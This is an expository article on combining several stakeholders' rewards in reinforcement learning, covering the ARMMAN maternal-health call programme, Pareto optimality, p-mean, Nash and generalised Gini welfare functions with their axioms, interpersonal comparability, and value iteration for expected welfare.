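# Aggregating stakeholder preferences in reinforcement learning policies that affect groups unequally

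## How one policy affects several groups differently

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Textbook problems mostly have one reward, and so one standard for the best policy. But many real policies affect many people at once, and an action that helps some may do nothing for others or harm them. Someone then has to combine those people's interests into one objective. Research on how to do this borrows from economics and from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its applications include dams, disaster relief and chatbots.

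A health programme in India shows the difficulty on a small scale. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. Many women stop listening after a while, so health workers also phone some of them. According to *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023), health workers can phone about 2–4% of enrolled women a week, which at the low end meant 46 calls for 2,252 women. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system deployed in April 2022 to choose whom to phone. The system received a reward of one point for each week in which a woman listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and zero otherwise.

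That reward counts every woman alike, and health workers sometimes want to put older, poorer or less educated women first. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, simulated 12 weeks of calls to 2,100 women under policies with different reward functions, and the benefits fell quite differently across age and education brackets. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, had a language model write the reward functions from plain-English requests. A request to prioritise low-income women did raise engagement among those women. It also lowered engagement among highly educated women, which nobody had asked for. Income and education are correlated, so calls that moved along one moved along the other, and a health worker who typed the request might never notice. (Real calls were too rare for a good estimate of their effect, so the researchers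 generated that part of the data. The case shows how a side effect arises, and says little about its size among real mothers.)

A policy does not always favour some groups over others. When ARMMAN staff examined the mothers that one algorithm had selected, they found no specific bias, according to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). The programme mainly enrols women from economically disadvantaged communities, which probably leaves less room for income bias. However, *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) warns that hand-written rewards that only maximise listening can produce unfair policies, because they ignore how calls are distributed across groups.

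### One environment, several reward functions

The standard model for such a problem is a Markov decision process with several reward functions. It has a set of states (in the health programme, which women listened last week), a set of actions (which women to phone this week) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The model also has N reward functions R_1, …, R_N, one for each stakeholder (a person or group the policy affects). In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) stress that the stakeholders share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and differ only in their rewards.

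A planner who runs a policy π for H steps can add up what each stakeholder receives along the way. Chance plays a part in both the actions and the transitions, so the total varies from run to run, and the usual summary is its expected value:

J_i(π) = E[R_i(s_1, a_1) + R_i(s_2, a_2) + … + R_i(s_H, a_H)]

The policy's return vector, (J_1(π), …, J_N(π)), has one number per stakeholder. If two policies have the same return vector, each stakeholder does equally well on average under both.

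Engineers often write a single reward from the start instead of a vector. For a reservoir with a power plant, they might set a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for electricity and a small penalty for each day on which farmers go short of water. They train a policy, look at what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this is a half-blind search, because the engineers see only the few combinations they try. Doubling the bonus for electricity also need not double the electricity produced. And the engineers end up deciding how much a flood matters compared with a dry field, when that decision belongs to a government or to the people who live there.

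### What Pareto optimality leaves open

Suppose there are two groups and three candidate policies, with these return vectors:

A = (9, 1), B = (5, 4), C = (4.2, 4.2)

Policy A gives group 1 a return of 9 and group 2 a return of 1. Policy B gives them 5 and 4, and policy C gives each group 4.2. One policy dominates another when it makes at least one stakeholder better off and none worse off, and a policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. A fourth policy with returns (4, 3) would be easy to reject, since B gives both groups more. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, because switching between any two of them makes one group worse off. Moving from A to B takes 4 from group 1 and gives 3 to group 2, while moving from B to C takes another 0.8 from group 1 and gives another 0.2 to group 2. More data would not settle the choice, because the returns are already exact. The planner has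 to judge whose gains are worth whose losses.

The set of Pareto optimal policies tends to be large. Suppose a planner has 210 calls to divide in a week between two groups of women who do not overlap, and each call helps only the woman who gets it. There are 211 ways to divide the calls between the groups, including the two that give one group no calls at all. Every division is Pareto optimal, provided that the calls within each group go to the women who gain most, because moving any call leaves one group worse off. Randomising adds more Pareto optimal policies. If the planner tosses a coin between A and B before the start, the expected returns are (7, 2.5), and none of the three original policies dominates that either.

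According to *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the full set of Pareto optimal policies always contains the best policy for any utility function that rises with the stakeholders' returns, so a planner who has the set can put off choosing a formula. However, the set can become too large to learn or search, according to the same paper. For this reason, *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a good approximation of the front (the return vectors of the Pareto optimal policies). Kim and colleagues add that a decision-maker who receives the full set still has no guidance on how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain.

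Checking for dominance is still worthwhile because ordinary methods can choose dominated options. In the simulations in *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues asked an earlier system to favour two groups at once. That system uses a language model both to write reward functions and to choose one. In many cases it chose a reward function that was dominated by another available one, and some of its choices harmed one of the two groups they were supposed to help.

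### What the disagreement is about

People who argue over a policy are often arguing about different things. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions involved in making a machine act on society's combined views: how to find out each person's views (measurement), how to combine them (aggregation), and whose views to include (standing). For policies with return vectors, people can therefore disagree about what each group wants, how to weigh the groups, and who counts as a group.

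What a group wants is at least partly a question of fact. SAHELI's reward stood for half a minute of listening, whereas the mothers presumably care about their own health and their babies'. Interviews or better records might show that group 2's return of 4 under policy B is wrong. Combining rewards can make such errors harder to challenge, as an example from Hayes and colleagues shows. A household robot smashes a vase, and the owner asks why it didn't swerve. With one combined reward, the robot can answer only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. With separate rewards, it can answer that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase to almost nothing but raised the risk of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner might reply that the robot overestimates the danger to the dog, which calls for a better estimate. Or she might accept the estimate but say that so small a risk was worth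 taking, which calls for different weights.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about weights. One official prefers A because it produces the largest total, and another prefers C because it leaves nobody behind, though both accept every entry in the three vectors. The line between measuring and weighing blurs only in the choice of units. Alamdari and colleagues note that doubling one stakeholder's rewards leaves that stakeholder's own best policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest sum. In the example, the sums are 10 for A, 9 for B and 8.4 for C. Doubling group 2's numbers changes the sums to 11, 13 and 12.6, so B overtakes A. This has the same effect as doubling group 2's weight, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

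Designers must also decide whose preferences count. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving more slowly uses less energy and pollutes less, which is better for nearly everyone else. He cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants favours them, because nobody outside it has any say. Designers can also exclude a group deliberately. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a voting rule over its stakeholders and chooses not to count the company that controls the system as one of them. That choice seems sensible for the paper's example, a chatbot that advises school pupils on university courses.

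Even when everybody is included, the way a planner sorts people into groups can change the result. Suppose that 80% of group 2 live in a town and 20% in outlying villages, and that the three policies treat them as follows:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2, average | Group 2, town | Group 2, villages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

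Group 2's average of 4 under B comes from 0.8 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 0.4. The villagers get 0.4 under B, less than half of what they get under A. The averages alone don't show this, and they make B and C look nearly equal for group 2 and both far better than A. With two groups, A has the highest average return (5, against 4.5 for B and 4.2 for C). If the villagers are treated as a third stakeholder and each stakeholder gets equal weight, the averages are about 3.7 for A, 3.4 for B and 4.2 for C, so C comes first even though no individual's outcome has changed.

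Researchers who publish experiments also have to choose how to group people. One of the test cases that Kim and colleagues use is a made-up natural disaster with 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, sorted by income (three levels), population density (two) and distance from critical infrastructure (two). The largest cluster has 2,782 people and the smallest 36. If each cluster counts equally, a resident of the smallest carries about 77 times the weight of a resident of the largest. Sorting the same people by income alone would leave three stakeholders and a different balance between them. Neither grouping is wrong, but the smaller a group is, the less data there is on what it needs.

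A vote can usefully settle the weights once the voters and the options are fixed. Baum takes the case for voting seriously because people should have a say in decisions that affect them and designers have no special right to impose their own ethics. But somebody must first decide who votes and how. He notes that in the United States and elsewhere, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws on his argument and expresses similar doubt that social choice procedures can settle standing, measurement and aggregation. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) similarly argue that combining people's views moves the moral decision elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see.

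### Shared outcomes and separate treatment

The severity of the conflict also depends on whether a policy can treat the groups differently. Hayes and colleagues describe a lake with a dam at its outlet. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the lake to stay within a certain range to prevent flooding and keep it fit for recreation. The lake has only one level at a time, so the operator can't keep it high for the farmers and low for the residents, and any compromise has to be on that shared level.

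A health worker can choose which women to phone, whereas a lake operator cannot target particular groups in this way. A reward function can also favour some people over others. In one example from *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues give two points for a person in the good state who has both favoured characteristics and one point for a person who has only one, which makes the first more likely to receive help. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* describes a system in which a manager reviews which categories of women received calls and can ask for a change. The test request was to move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3, whose members ARMMAN believed had more to gain.

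Where a policy can treat groups separately, they conflict only because they share a budget. Having enough health workers to phone everybody would end the conflict over calls, but the lake can have only one level, however many dam operators there are. Less is also at stake when the scarce item supplements something that everyone receives. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that all participants get the automated health message whether or not they are due a call, and that any woman can request a call through a free missed-call service. A chatbot can treat groups separately if it adapts its answers to the person asking, but not if it gives everyone the same answers.

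In the two-group example, if the groups could be treated separately and had no common budget, group 1 could have policy A and group 2 could have policy C. The return vector would be (9, 4.2), which dominates all three original policies, so no aggregation would be needed. That vector is unattainable if the groups share an outcome, or if they share a budget and money is short.

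## Scoring the outcomes of several groups with a welfare function

When groups share an outcome or a budget, the planner still has to choose among policies that nobody can improve on for free. A welfare function turns each return vector into one score for society, and the planner picks the policy with the highest score. The best-known welfare functions belong to one family, the p-means or power means. For positive returns x_1, …, x_N and any number p except zero, the p-mean is

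W_p(x) = ((x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean (the Nth root of the product of the returns), known as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest return, known as egalitarian welfare. The three policies from the earlier example, A = (9, 1), B = (5, 4) and C = (4.2, 4.2), get these scores:

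| p | A | B | C | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (utilitarian) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | A |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.49 | 4.2 | B |
| 0 (Nash) | 3 | 4.47 | 4.2 | B |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4.44 | 4.2 | B |
| −10 | 1.07 | 4.24 | 4.2 | B |
| −20 | 1.04 | 4.14 | 4.2 | C |
| minus infinity (egalitarian) | 1 | 4 | 4.2 | C |

The choice switches from A to B when p drops below about 0.74, and from B to C only when p drops below about −13. Moving from B to C raises the score only at an extremely low p because group 1 loses four times as much as group 2 gains. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* that a p-mean never rises as p falls. C's score doesn't change with p because its two returns are equal.

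The parameter p controls how much more a small gain counts when it goes to a group with a low return. The gain's weight is proportional to x^(p−1), where x is the group's return. Under policy A, group 1's return is nine times group 2's. An extra hundredth of a point for group 2 therefore counts as much as the same gain for group 1 at p = 1, nine times as much at p = 0, and 81 times as much at p = −1.

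For any finite p, the p-mean also ranks policies in the same order as an average of transformed returns. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) transforms each return t into (t^p − 1)/p, or log t when p = 0. Ranking policies by Nash welfare, the p = 0 case, is therefore equivalent to ranking them by the average logarithm of returns, so doubling one group's return exactly makes up for halving another's.

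### Which axioms lead to the p-means

Many other formulas could also turn a vector into a score. Economists narrow them down by stating axioms, which are conditions an acceptable formula should meet, and finding which formulas satisfy them. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) adapts a theorem by Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman for this purpose.

Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever one group gains and nobody loses. The minimum fails this test, because raising group 1's return from 5 to 9 while group 2 stays at 1 leaves the minimum at 1. Egalitarian welfare therefore enters the family only as a limit. The leximin ordering fixes this by comparing the second-worst-off groups when the worst-off groups tie, and so on upwards. However, leximin fails continuity, the axiom that rules out sudden reversals. It ranks (4, 9) above (4, 5),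 but raising the 4 in (4, 5) by any amount, even to 4.001, reverses the ranking.

Symmetry means that swapping the groups' names changes nothing, so a formula can't favour a group because of its label. Cousins does allow weights, mainly to reflect population. In the weighted p-mean, each group's share of the population replaces the factor 1/N. This solves part of the earlier problem of how to draw the groups. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are equally large and the planner again splits group 2 into townspeople (80%) and villagers (20%). With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the averages are again 5, 4.5 and 4.2, so the split no longer matters to a utilitarian. It still matters for Nash welfare, because the villagers' return of 0.4 lowers B's score from 4.47 to about 3.85, below C's 4.2.

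Under another axiom, independence of unconcerned agents, a group with the same return under two policies should not affect which policy ranks higher. This excludes, for example, a formula that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, since an unaffected group may be at either end of that gap.

Independence of common scale requires that multiplying everybody's returns by the same positive number not change the ranking. The sum of the returns plus the sum of their squares, an example from Roberts (2006), *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, fails this requirement. It gives (1, 5) and (3, 4) the same score, 32. If all the returns are doubled, (1, 5) scores higher, 116 to 114. If they are halved, it scores lower, 9.5 to 9.75. A planner who used this formula could change the decision by counting in half-hours instead of hours.

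Any welfare function that meets these five axioms ranks policies in the same order as some p-mean. Cousins adds two axioms that fix the units: doubling all returns must double the score, and if everybody gets 1, the score must be 1. The function must then equal that p-mean. Cousins later derived the same family from weaker axioms in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*.

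So far p could be any number. At p = 2, the vector (9, 1) scores about 6.4 and (5, 5) scores only 5, so the less equal vector scores higher. The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle rules this out. In Cousins's version, a vector must score at least as high as another with the same average if each of its returns is at least as close to that average. This limits p to 1 or less. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) has a stricter version in which an equalising transfer must raise the score. This also excludes p = 1, where the score is the average and doesn't change when one group gives a point to another. Both versions still allow many values of p, so the principle only loosely limits how much weight equality gets.

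The p-means also require returns that are not negative. If any group's return is zero, the score is zero for every p ≤ 0, so Nash welfare is the same whether a policy leaves one group with zero or all of them. Many real rewards are negative because they are penalties, such as a penalty for flooding. For losses, Cousins recommends minimising a p-mean with p of at least 1, which puts extra weight on the group that suffers most. This is equivalent to turning losses into gains and maximising welfare only in the average and worst-off cases.

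### Weighting groups by rank

The generalised Gini welfare function takes a different approach. The planner sorts the returns from lowest to highest, writes them as x_(1) ≤ … ≤ x_(N), and computes

W(x) = w_1 x_(1) + w_2 x_(2) + … + w_N x_(N)

The weights add up to 1 and never increase from one rank to the next. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on w_1 gives the minimum. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, require positive, strictly decreasing weights. With these weights, the function increases when any group's return increases, or when a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them. Its value doesn't depend on which group receives which return.

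With two groups, the rule has one parameter, w, which is the weight on whichever group is worse off. The scores are 9 − 8w for A, 5 − w for B and 4.2 for C. A scores highest when w is below 4/7 (about 0.57), B between 4/7 and 0.8, and C above 0.8. An official can probably decide more easily whether the worse-off group should count for 70% of the score than whether p should be −2 or −5.

Weighting groups by rank gives up independence of unconcerned agents, the principle that a group unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence it. Suppose that a third group gets the same return under A as under B, and the weights are 0.6 for the worst-off group and 0.2 for each of the others. If the third group gets 0, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8. If it gets 10, A scores 4.4 and B scores 5.4. The third group's return determines which policy scores higher, because at 0 the third group takes the bottom rank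 and group 2 loses the 0.6 weight. People who think that priority belongs to the worst-off in the whole society may accept this, but a planner can't compare two policies this way without data on groups that neither policy affects.

### The axiomatic case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only Nash welfare satisfies a small set of axioms. Three are familiar: a policy that dominates another must score higher, swapping the stakeholders' names must not change the score, and the score must vary continuously as the planner blends one policy into another. (Mandal and Gan blend policies by averaging their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state-action pair, because this averages the returns too.) The fourth axiom requires the planner to rank two policies the same way in two different problems if the ratio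 of each stakeholder's return under one policy to their return under the other is the same in both problems. Moving from B to A multiplies group 1's return by 1.8 and divides group 2's by 4, so under this axiom the ranking of A and B may depend only on those two factors.

We can see why this leads to the product of the returns in the case of two groups. Since the groups' names don't matter, (1, 4) and (4, 1) are equally good. Going from (4, 1) to (1, 4) divides group 1's return by 4 and multiplies group 2's by 4. Going from (20, 1) to (5, 4) does the same, so these two are also equally good. By the same reasoning, policy C's returns of (4.2, 4.2) are as good as (17.64, 1). Policy B, with (5, 4), is therefore as good as (20, 1), C is as good as (17.64, 1), and A is already (9, 1). Group 2's return is 1 in all three vectors, so group 1's return decides the ranking, with B first, C second and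 A last. Group 1's returns in these vectors are the products of each policy's original returns.

Mandal and Gan prove the general result for any number of stakeholders, provided that every state has at least four available actions. They show that minimum welfare fails the Pareto axiom and the ratio axiom, and that generalised Gini welfare fails the ratio axiom whatever its weights. They also prove that the Nash policy gives each of n stakeholders at least 1/n of what she would get under the policy that maximises the minimum. With two groups that is half, which is some protection. With 12 groups it is a twelfth, and the bound is tight. (They also show that Nash welfare is harder to learn when the transition probabilities are unknown.)

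The choice of p depends almost entirely on the ratio axiom. Cousins's axioms require only that a common change of scale leave the ranking unchanged, and they allow every p up to 1. Mandal and Gan in effect require the same for separate changes of scale, which leaves only p = 0. Someone who finds it absurd that (20, 1) is as good as (5, 4), because a return of 1 means hunger, should reject the axiom and with it the uniqueness result. The axiom seems much more plausible if nobody can tell whether a return of 1 for group 2 is large or small compared with group 1's 20.

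### Whether the groups' numbers are comparable

A reward function comes with units and a zero point, and both can be arbitrary. Like the doubling of group 2's rewards earlier, adding a constant to a stakeholder's reward at every step of a run of fixed length leaves that stakeholder's own best policy unchanged but can alter society's choice. The effect depends on the welfare function:

| Change to the returns | Utilitarian choice | Nash choice | Egalitarian choice |
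| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A | B | C |
| Double group 2's | B | B | B |
| Add 10 to group 2's | A | A | A |
| Double both groups' | A | B | C |
| Add 12 to both groups' | A | A | C |

Doubling group 2's returns doubles all three products, so Nash welfare still picks B. Adding 10 to group 2's returns instead gives A = (9, 11), B = (5, 14) and C = (4.2, 14.2), with products of 99, 70 and about 60. Nash welfare now picks A, because group 2's gain of 3 from A to B is small relative to its new returns. Egalitarian welfare also switches to A, since group 1 is now worst off under every policy. The utilitarian choice stays the same under any such shift. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) uses this property to characterise utilitarian welfare, since a rule unaffected by separate shifts of each person's zero is essentially utilitarian.

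Society's choice should respond to a change in the numbers if it reflects a real change in people's lives. Weymark (2016) and a co-author criticize the standard theory for not separating a change in well-being from a change of measuring scale. A utilitarian is right to switch to B if better records show that a phone call does group 2 twice as much good as anyone thought, but the switch is accidental if an engineer has only rescaled one reward function to make training more stable.

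Roberts summarises which rules each kind of comparison can support, and *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) matches them to values of p. In the table below, the Nash welfare row follows from Mandal and Gan's axioms, and a and b are arbitrary constants, with b positive.

| What the planner can compare | Changes that must not matter | Rules that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
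| Nothing between groups | a_i + b_i x_i, different for each group | None except dictatorship |
| Who is worse off | The same increasing function for all | Egalitarian |
| Whose gain is larger | a_i + b x_i | Utilitarian |
| Both levels and gains | a + b x_i | Utilitarian, egalitarian |
| Proportional gains, from each group's own fixed zero | b_i x_i | Nash |
| How many times better off one group is than another | b x_i | Every p-mean |

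The first row is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one social ranking, follows unanimous preferences, compares two options without regard to the others and makes nobody a dictator. He proved that no such rule exists when there are at least three options. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help if every person has a private scale. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think that the most promising way out is to allow comparisons between people. (Some methods instead avoid the problem by ignoring scale and having stakeholders vote over policies.)

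Two of the rows need further conditions. If only levels can be compared, welfare could also be measured by the level of the best-off group, and Roberts needs a mild equity condition to exclude this. If both levels and gains can be compared, the short list is complete only under independence of unconcerned agents. A planner who gives up that axiom can also use generalised Gini welfare, which ranks outcomes the same way when every group's utility is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor.

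Even comparing both levels and gains across groups doesn't allow a p-mean strictly between the average and the minimum. Roberts explains why with the vectors (10, 10) and (8, 14). Suppose that a planner considers them equally good. Halving all returns and adding 5 can't change this judgment, so (10, 10) and (9, 12) must also be equally good. Doubling the original returns and subtracting 10 can't change it either, so the same holds for (10, 10) and (6, 18). The planner's tolerance for a small inequality thus fixes the tolerance for a large one. Under Nash welfare, by contrast, (10, 10) is as good as (8, 12.5) but better than (6, 15).

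Most p-means therefore require the scale in the last row of the table, on which it makes sense to say that one group is three times as well off as another. Nebel (2024) describes such a scale as the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. Roberts doubts that people even understand such ratio statements, though they easily understand that one person is better off than another. Hervé Moulin, in his 2003 textbook on fair division, thinks that whether welfare can be compared between people depends on the case. The distance from someone's home to a public facility is an objective fact, and so, largely, is the amount of a drug that a patient needs, but the pleasure of eating a piece of cake has no common scale. By that test, weeks in which a mother listened to health messages are comparable as a count, with a natural zero, though a week of listening may not be worth the same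 to every mother.

A rough comparison between groups can be enough to choose a policy. In Sen's example, nobody needs a precise scale to know that Nero's pleasure from the burning of Rome was smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans. In the running example, let one unit of group 2's return be worth c units of group 1's. A utilitarian then picks A if c is below 4/3, B if c is between 4/3 and 4, and C if c is above 4. An official who is sure only that c is between 1.5 and 3 knows enough to choose B.

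### Harsanyi's argument for adding up returns

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding up utilities, based on choices under risk. Suppose each stakeholder ranks risky prospects by their expected return, and the planner ranks them by the expected value of some score. Harsanyi proved that if the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every stakeholder is, the score must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns. If the planner also follows unanimous preferences, no weight needs to be negative.

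The planner is indifferent whenever all the stakeholders are, so the score can depend only on the return vector. Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies. The resulting return vector is halfway between those of the two policies, and because the planner goes by expected values, the score must be halfway between their scores. The same reasoning applies to any pair of policies, and to a biased coin if the averages are weighted by its probabilities. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

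Nash welfare conflicts with these assumptions. Suppose one outcome gives two groups returns of (9, 1) and another gives them (1, 9), so that each outcome has a Nash welfare of 3. A coin toss between them gives each group an expected return of 5, and both groups prefer it to C, which gives each of them 4.2 for certain. A planner who scores the outcome after the toss gets 3 either way, and so chooses C even though both groups prefer the toss. If the planner scores the expected returns instead, the toss gets 5 and is chosen, but it then ranks above both of its possible outcomes, which is impossible if lotteries are ranked by their expected scores.

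Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a planner still has to compare the groups to set them. It also doesn't imply that A is best, because C has the highest weighted sum when group 2's weight is more than four times group 1's.

Egalitarians object to the assumptions. John Rawls argued in 1971 that adding up utilities treats society like one person who accepts a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, whereas in society different people bear the loss and enjoy the gain. Peter Diamond (1967) attacked the requirement that society rank prospects by expected values. In his view, a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is better than either outcome because it gives both groups a fair chance. But once the coin has landed on (9, 1), by the same reasoning, it would be better to toss it again. Other egalitarians judge only the final outcomes and prefer C, since one group will end up with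 1 whichever way the coin falls, but they have to overrule both groups, which would choose the toss.

The difference between the two egalitarian positions matters less in practice when the planner tosses the coin often. If the planner tosses it every week for years, both groups will average close to 5 a week and the two positions will nearly coincide. The difference matters more when a single toss settles an irreversible decision, because one group then permanently gets 1.

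## Finding the policy that maximises a welfare function

A welfare function ranks any two policies, but a planner can't score every policy. With 20 states and 5 actions in each, there are about 95 trillion policies, not counting those that randomise. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this search with a shortcut that fails for most welfare functions.

### Why the best next action depends on the past

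The shortcut is the Bellman equation. It sets the value of a state equal to the reward for the best next action plus the expected value of the state that follows:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')]

Here P(s' | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. A program can work backwards from the end of a run, storing one number for each combination of state and number of steps left. It can ignore the past because rewards add up, so any reward earned before reaching a state adds the same amount to every option. The same holds for a weighted sum of several stakeholders' rewards.

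The Bellman equation can select the wrong action when the objective is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the stakeholders' returns. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a planner who can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0) to what two stakeholders already have. On future rewards alone, the first option has a Nash welfare of 1 and the second 0, so the Bellman equation selects the first. But if the stakeholders have already received (0, 10), the first option brings the totals to (1, 11), with a Nash welfare of about 3.3, while the second brings them to (10, 10), with a Nash welfare of 10.

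Their other example is a taxi that serves neighbourhoods A and B. Each ride earns a point for its neighbourhood. The taxi starts in A with three time slots left, and driving to the other neighbourhood takes one slot. It can stay in A for returns of (3, 0), go straight to B for (0, 2), or serve one ride in each for (1, 1). Only the last has a Nash welfare above zero. To achieve it, the taxi has to serve a ride at its first decision in A and leave at its second. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, can't do this reliably. At best, it leaves A with probability 1/2 at each decision and achieves (1, 1) in a quarter of runs.

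Giving the neighbourhoods different weights doesn't make (1, 1) come first either. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the three options score 3w, 1 and 2(1 − w). For (1, 1) to come first, w would have to be both at most 1/3 and at least 1/2, which is impossible.

### Scoring each run or scoring the average

When returns vary by chance, a planner can apply the welfare function at two different points. Welfare of expected returns averages each stakeholder's return over runs and then applies the function. Expected welfare applies the function to each run and then averages the scores. (The technical literature calls them SER and ESR, for scalarised expected return and expected scalarised return.)

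The two measures can disagree, as with the earlier coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). For a fair coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10), the Nash welfare of the expected returns is 5.5, while the expected Nash welfare is about 3.16. A certain (4, 4) scores 4 on both measures, so the planner chooses the coin toss under the first and the certain outcome under the second. For any concave welfare function, which includes every p-mean with p of at most 1, expected welfare never exceeds the welfare of the expected returns. The two are always equal for the plain average.

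The taxi's best policy changes in the same way. If the taxi tosses a coin to choose between staying in A and going straight to B, the expected returns are (1.5, 1). Their Nash welfare is about 1.22, which is higher than the 1 from serving both neighbourhoods. But every run of the coin-toss policy leaves one neighbourhood without a ride, so the policy's expected welfare is zero.

The choice of formula also matters for expected welfare, because the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank guaranteed outcomes identically but can rank risky ones differently. A coin toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) has an expected geometric mean of 5, which is better than the 4 for a guaranteed (4, 4). With logarithms, the coin toss is only as good as a guaranteed (3, 3), so the guaranteed (4, 4) is better. A planner who uses expected welfare therefore has to choose an attitude to risk as well as to inequality.

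Researchers disagree about whether expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns secures fairness. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, defend expected welfare. They compare a policy that gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always gives slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). The first policy scores higher on welfare of expected returns, though it leaves somebody with nothing in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that a planner must use the welfare of expected returns.

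That reason is weak because both measures apply the same nonlinear function. A better argument for their side is the earlier one from Harsanyi's theorem, that maximising expected welfare can mean rejecting a coin toss that every stakeholder prefers.

The right measure probably depends on whether a good run can make up for a bad one, as with the weekly coin toss discussed earlier. Peng and colleagues think that welfare of expected returns makes sense for repeated decisions, but note that it doesn't optimise the welfare of any particular run. Suppose the coin is tossed twice and the stakeholders care only about their totals. Half the time they end up with (11, 11), and otherwise one has 20 and the other 2. The expected Nash welfare of these totals is about 8.7, compared with 8 for two rounds of (4, 4), so after only two rounds expected welfare now favours the coin as well. This reasoning applies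 to a delivery service with the same customers every day, but not to a food shortage in which people can't wait for the next round.

### Expected welfare: remembering what each group has received

The Bellman equation works again if the program treats past rewards as part of the state. Let x be the vector of rewards received so far and t the number of steps left. Peng and colleagues prove that, leaving out discounting, the best achievable expected welfare satisfies

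V(s, x, t) = max over a of Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s', x + R(s, a), t − 1), with V(s, x, 0) = W(x)

The program applies the welfare function W only at the end, to the totals. After one ride in A, the taxi has x = (1, 0) and two slots left. If it drives to B and serves a ride there, the totals become (1, 1). If it serves another ride in A, the final welfare can't be above zero, so the taxi leaves A.

Reward-Aware Value Iteration takes as input the transition probabilities, the vector rewards, the welfare function and the number of steps T. It rounds x, the vector of rewards accumulated so far, to a grid with spacing α and fills in a table of values, starting with zero steps left and working backwards. For a smooth welfare function, a fine enough grid guarantees a policy within any chosen error of the best. The running time is proportional to (T/α)^d, where d is the number of stakeholders. With ten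 steps and a spacing of 1, two stakeholders need 121 grid points for each state, and 12 stakeholders need about 3 trillion. The program ran about 560 times as fast on one graphics processor as on an ordinary processor, but each additional stakeholder in this example multiplies the grid by 11.

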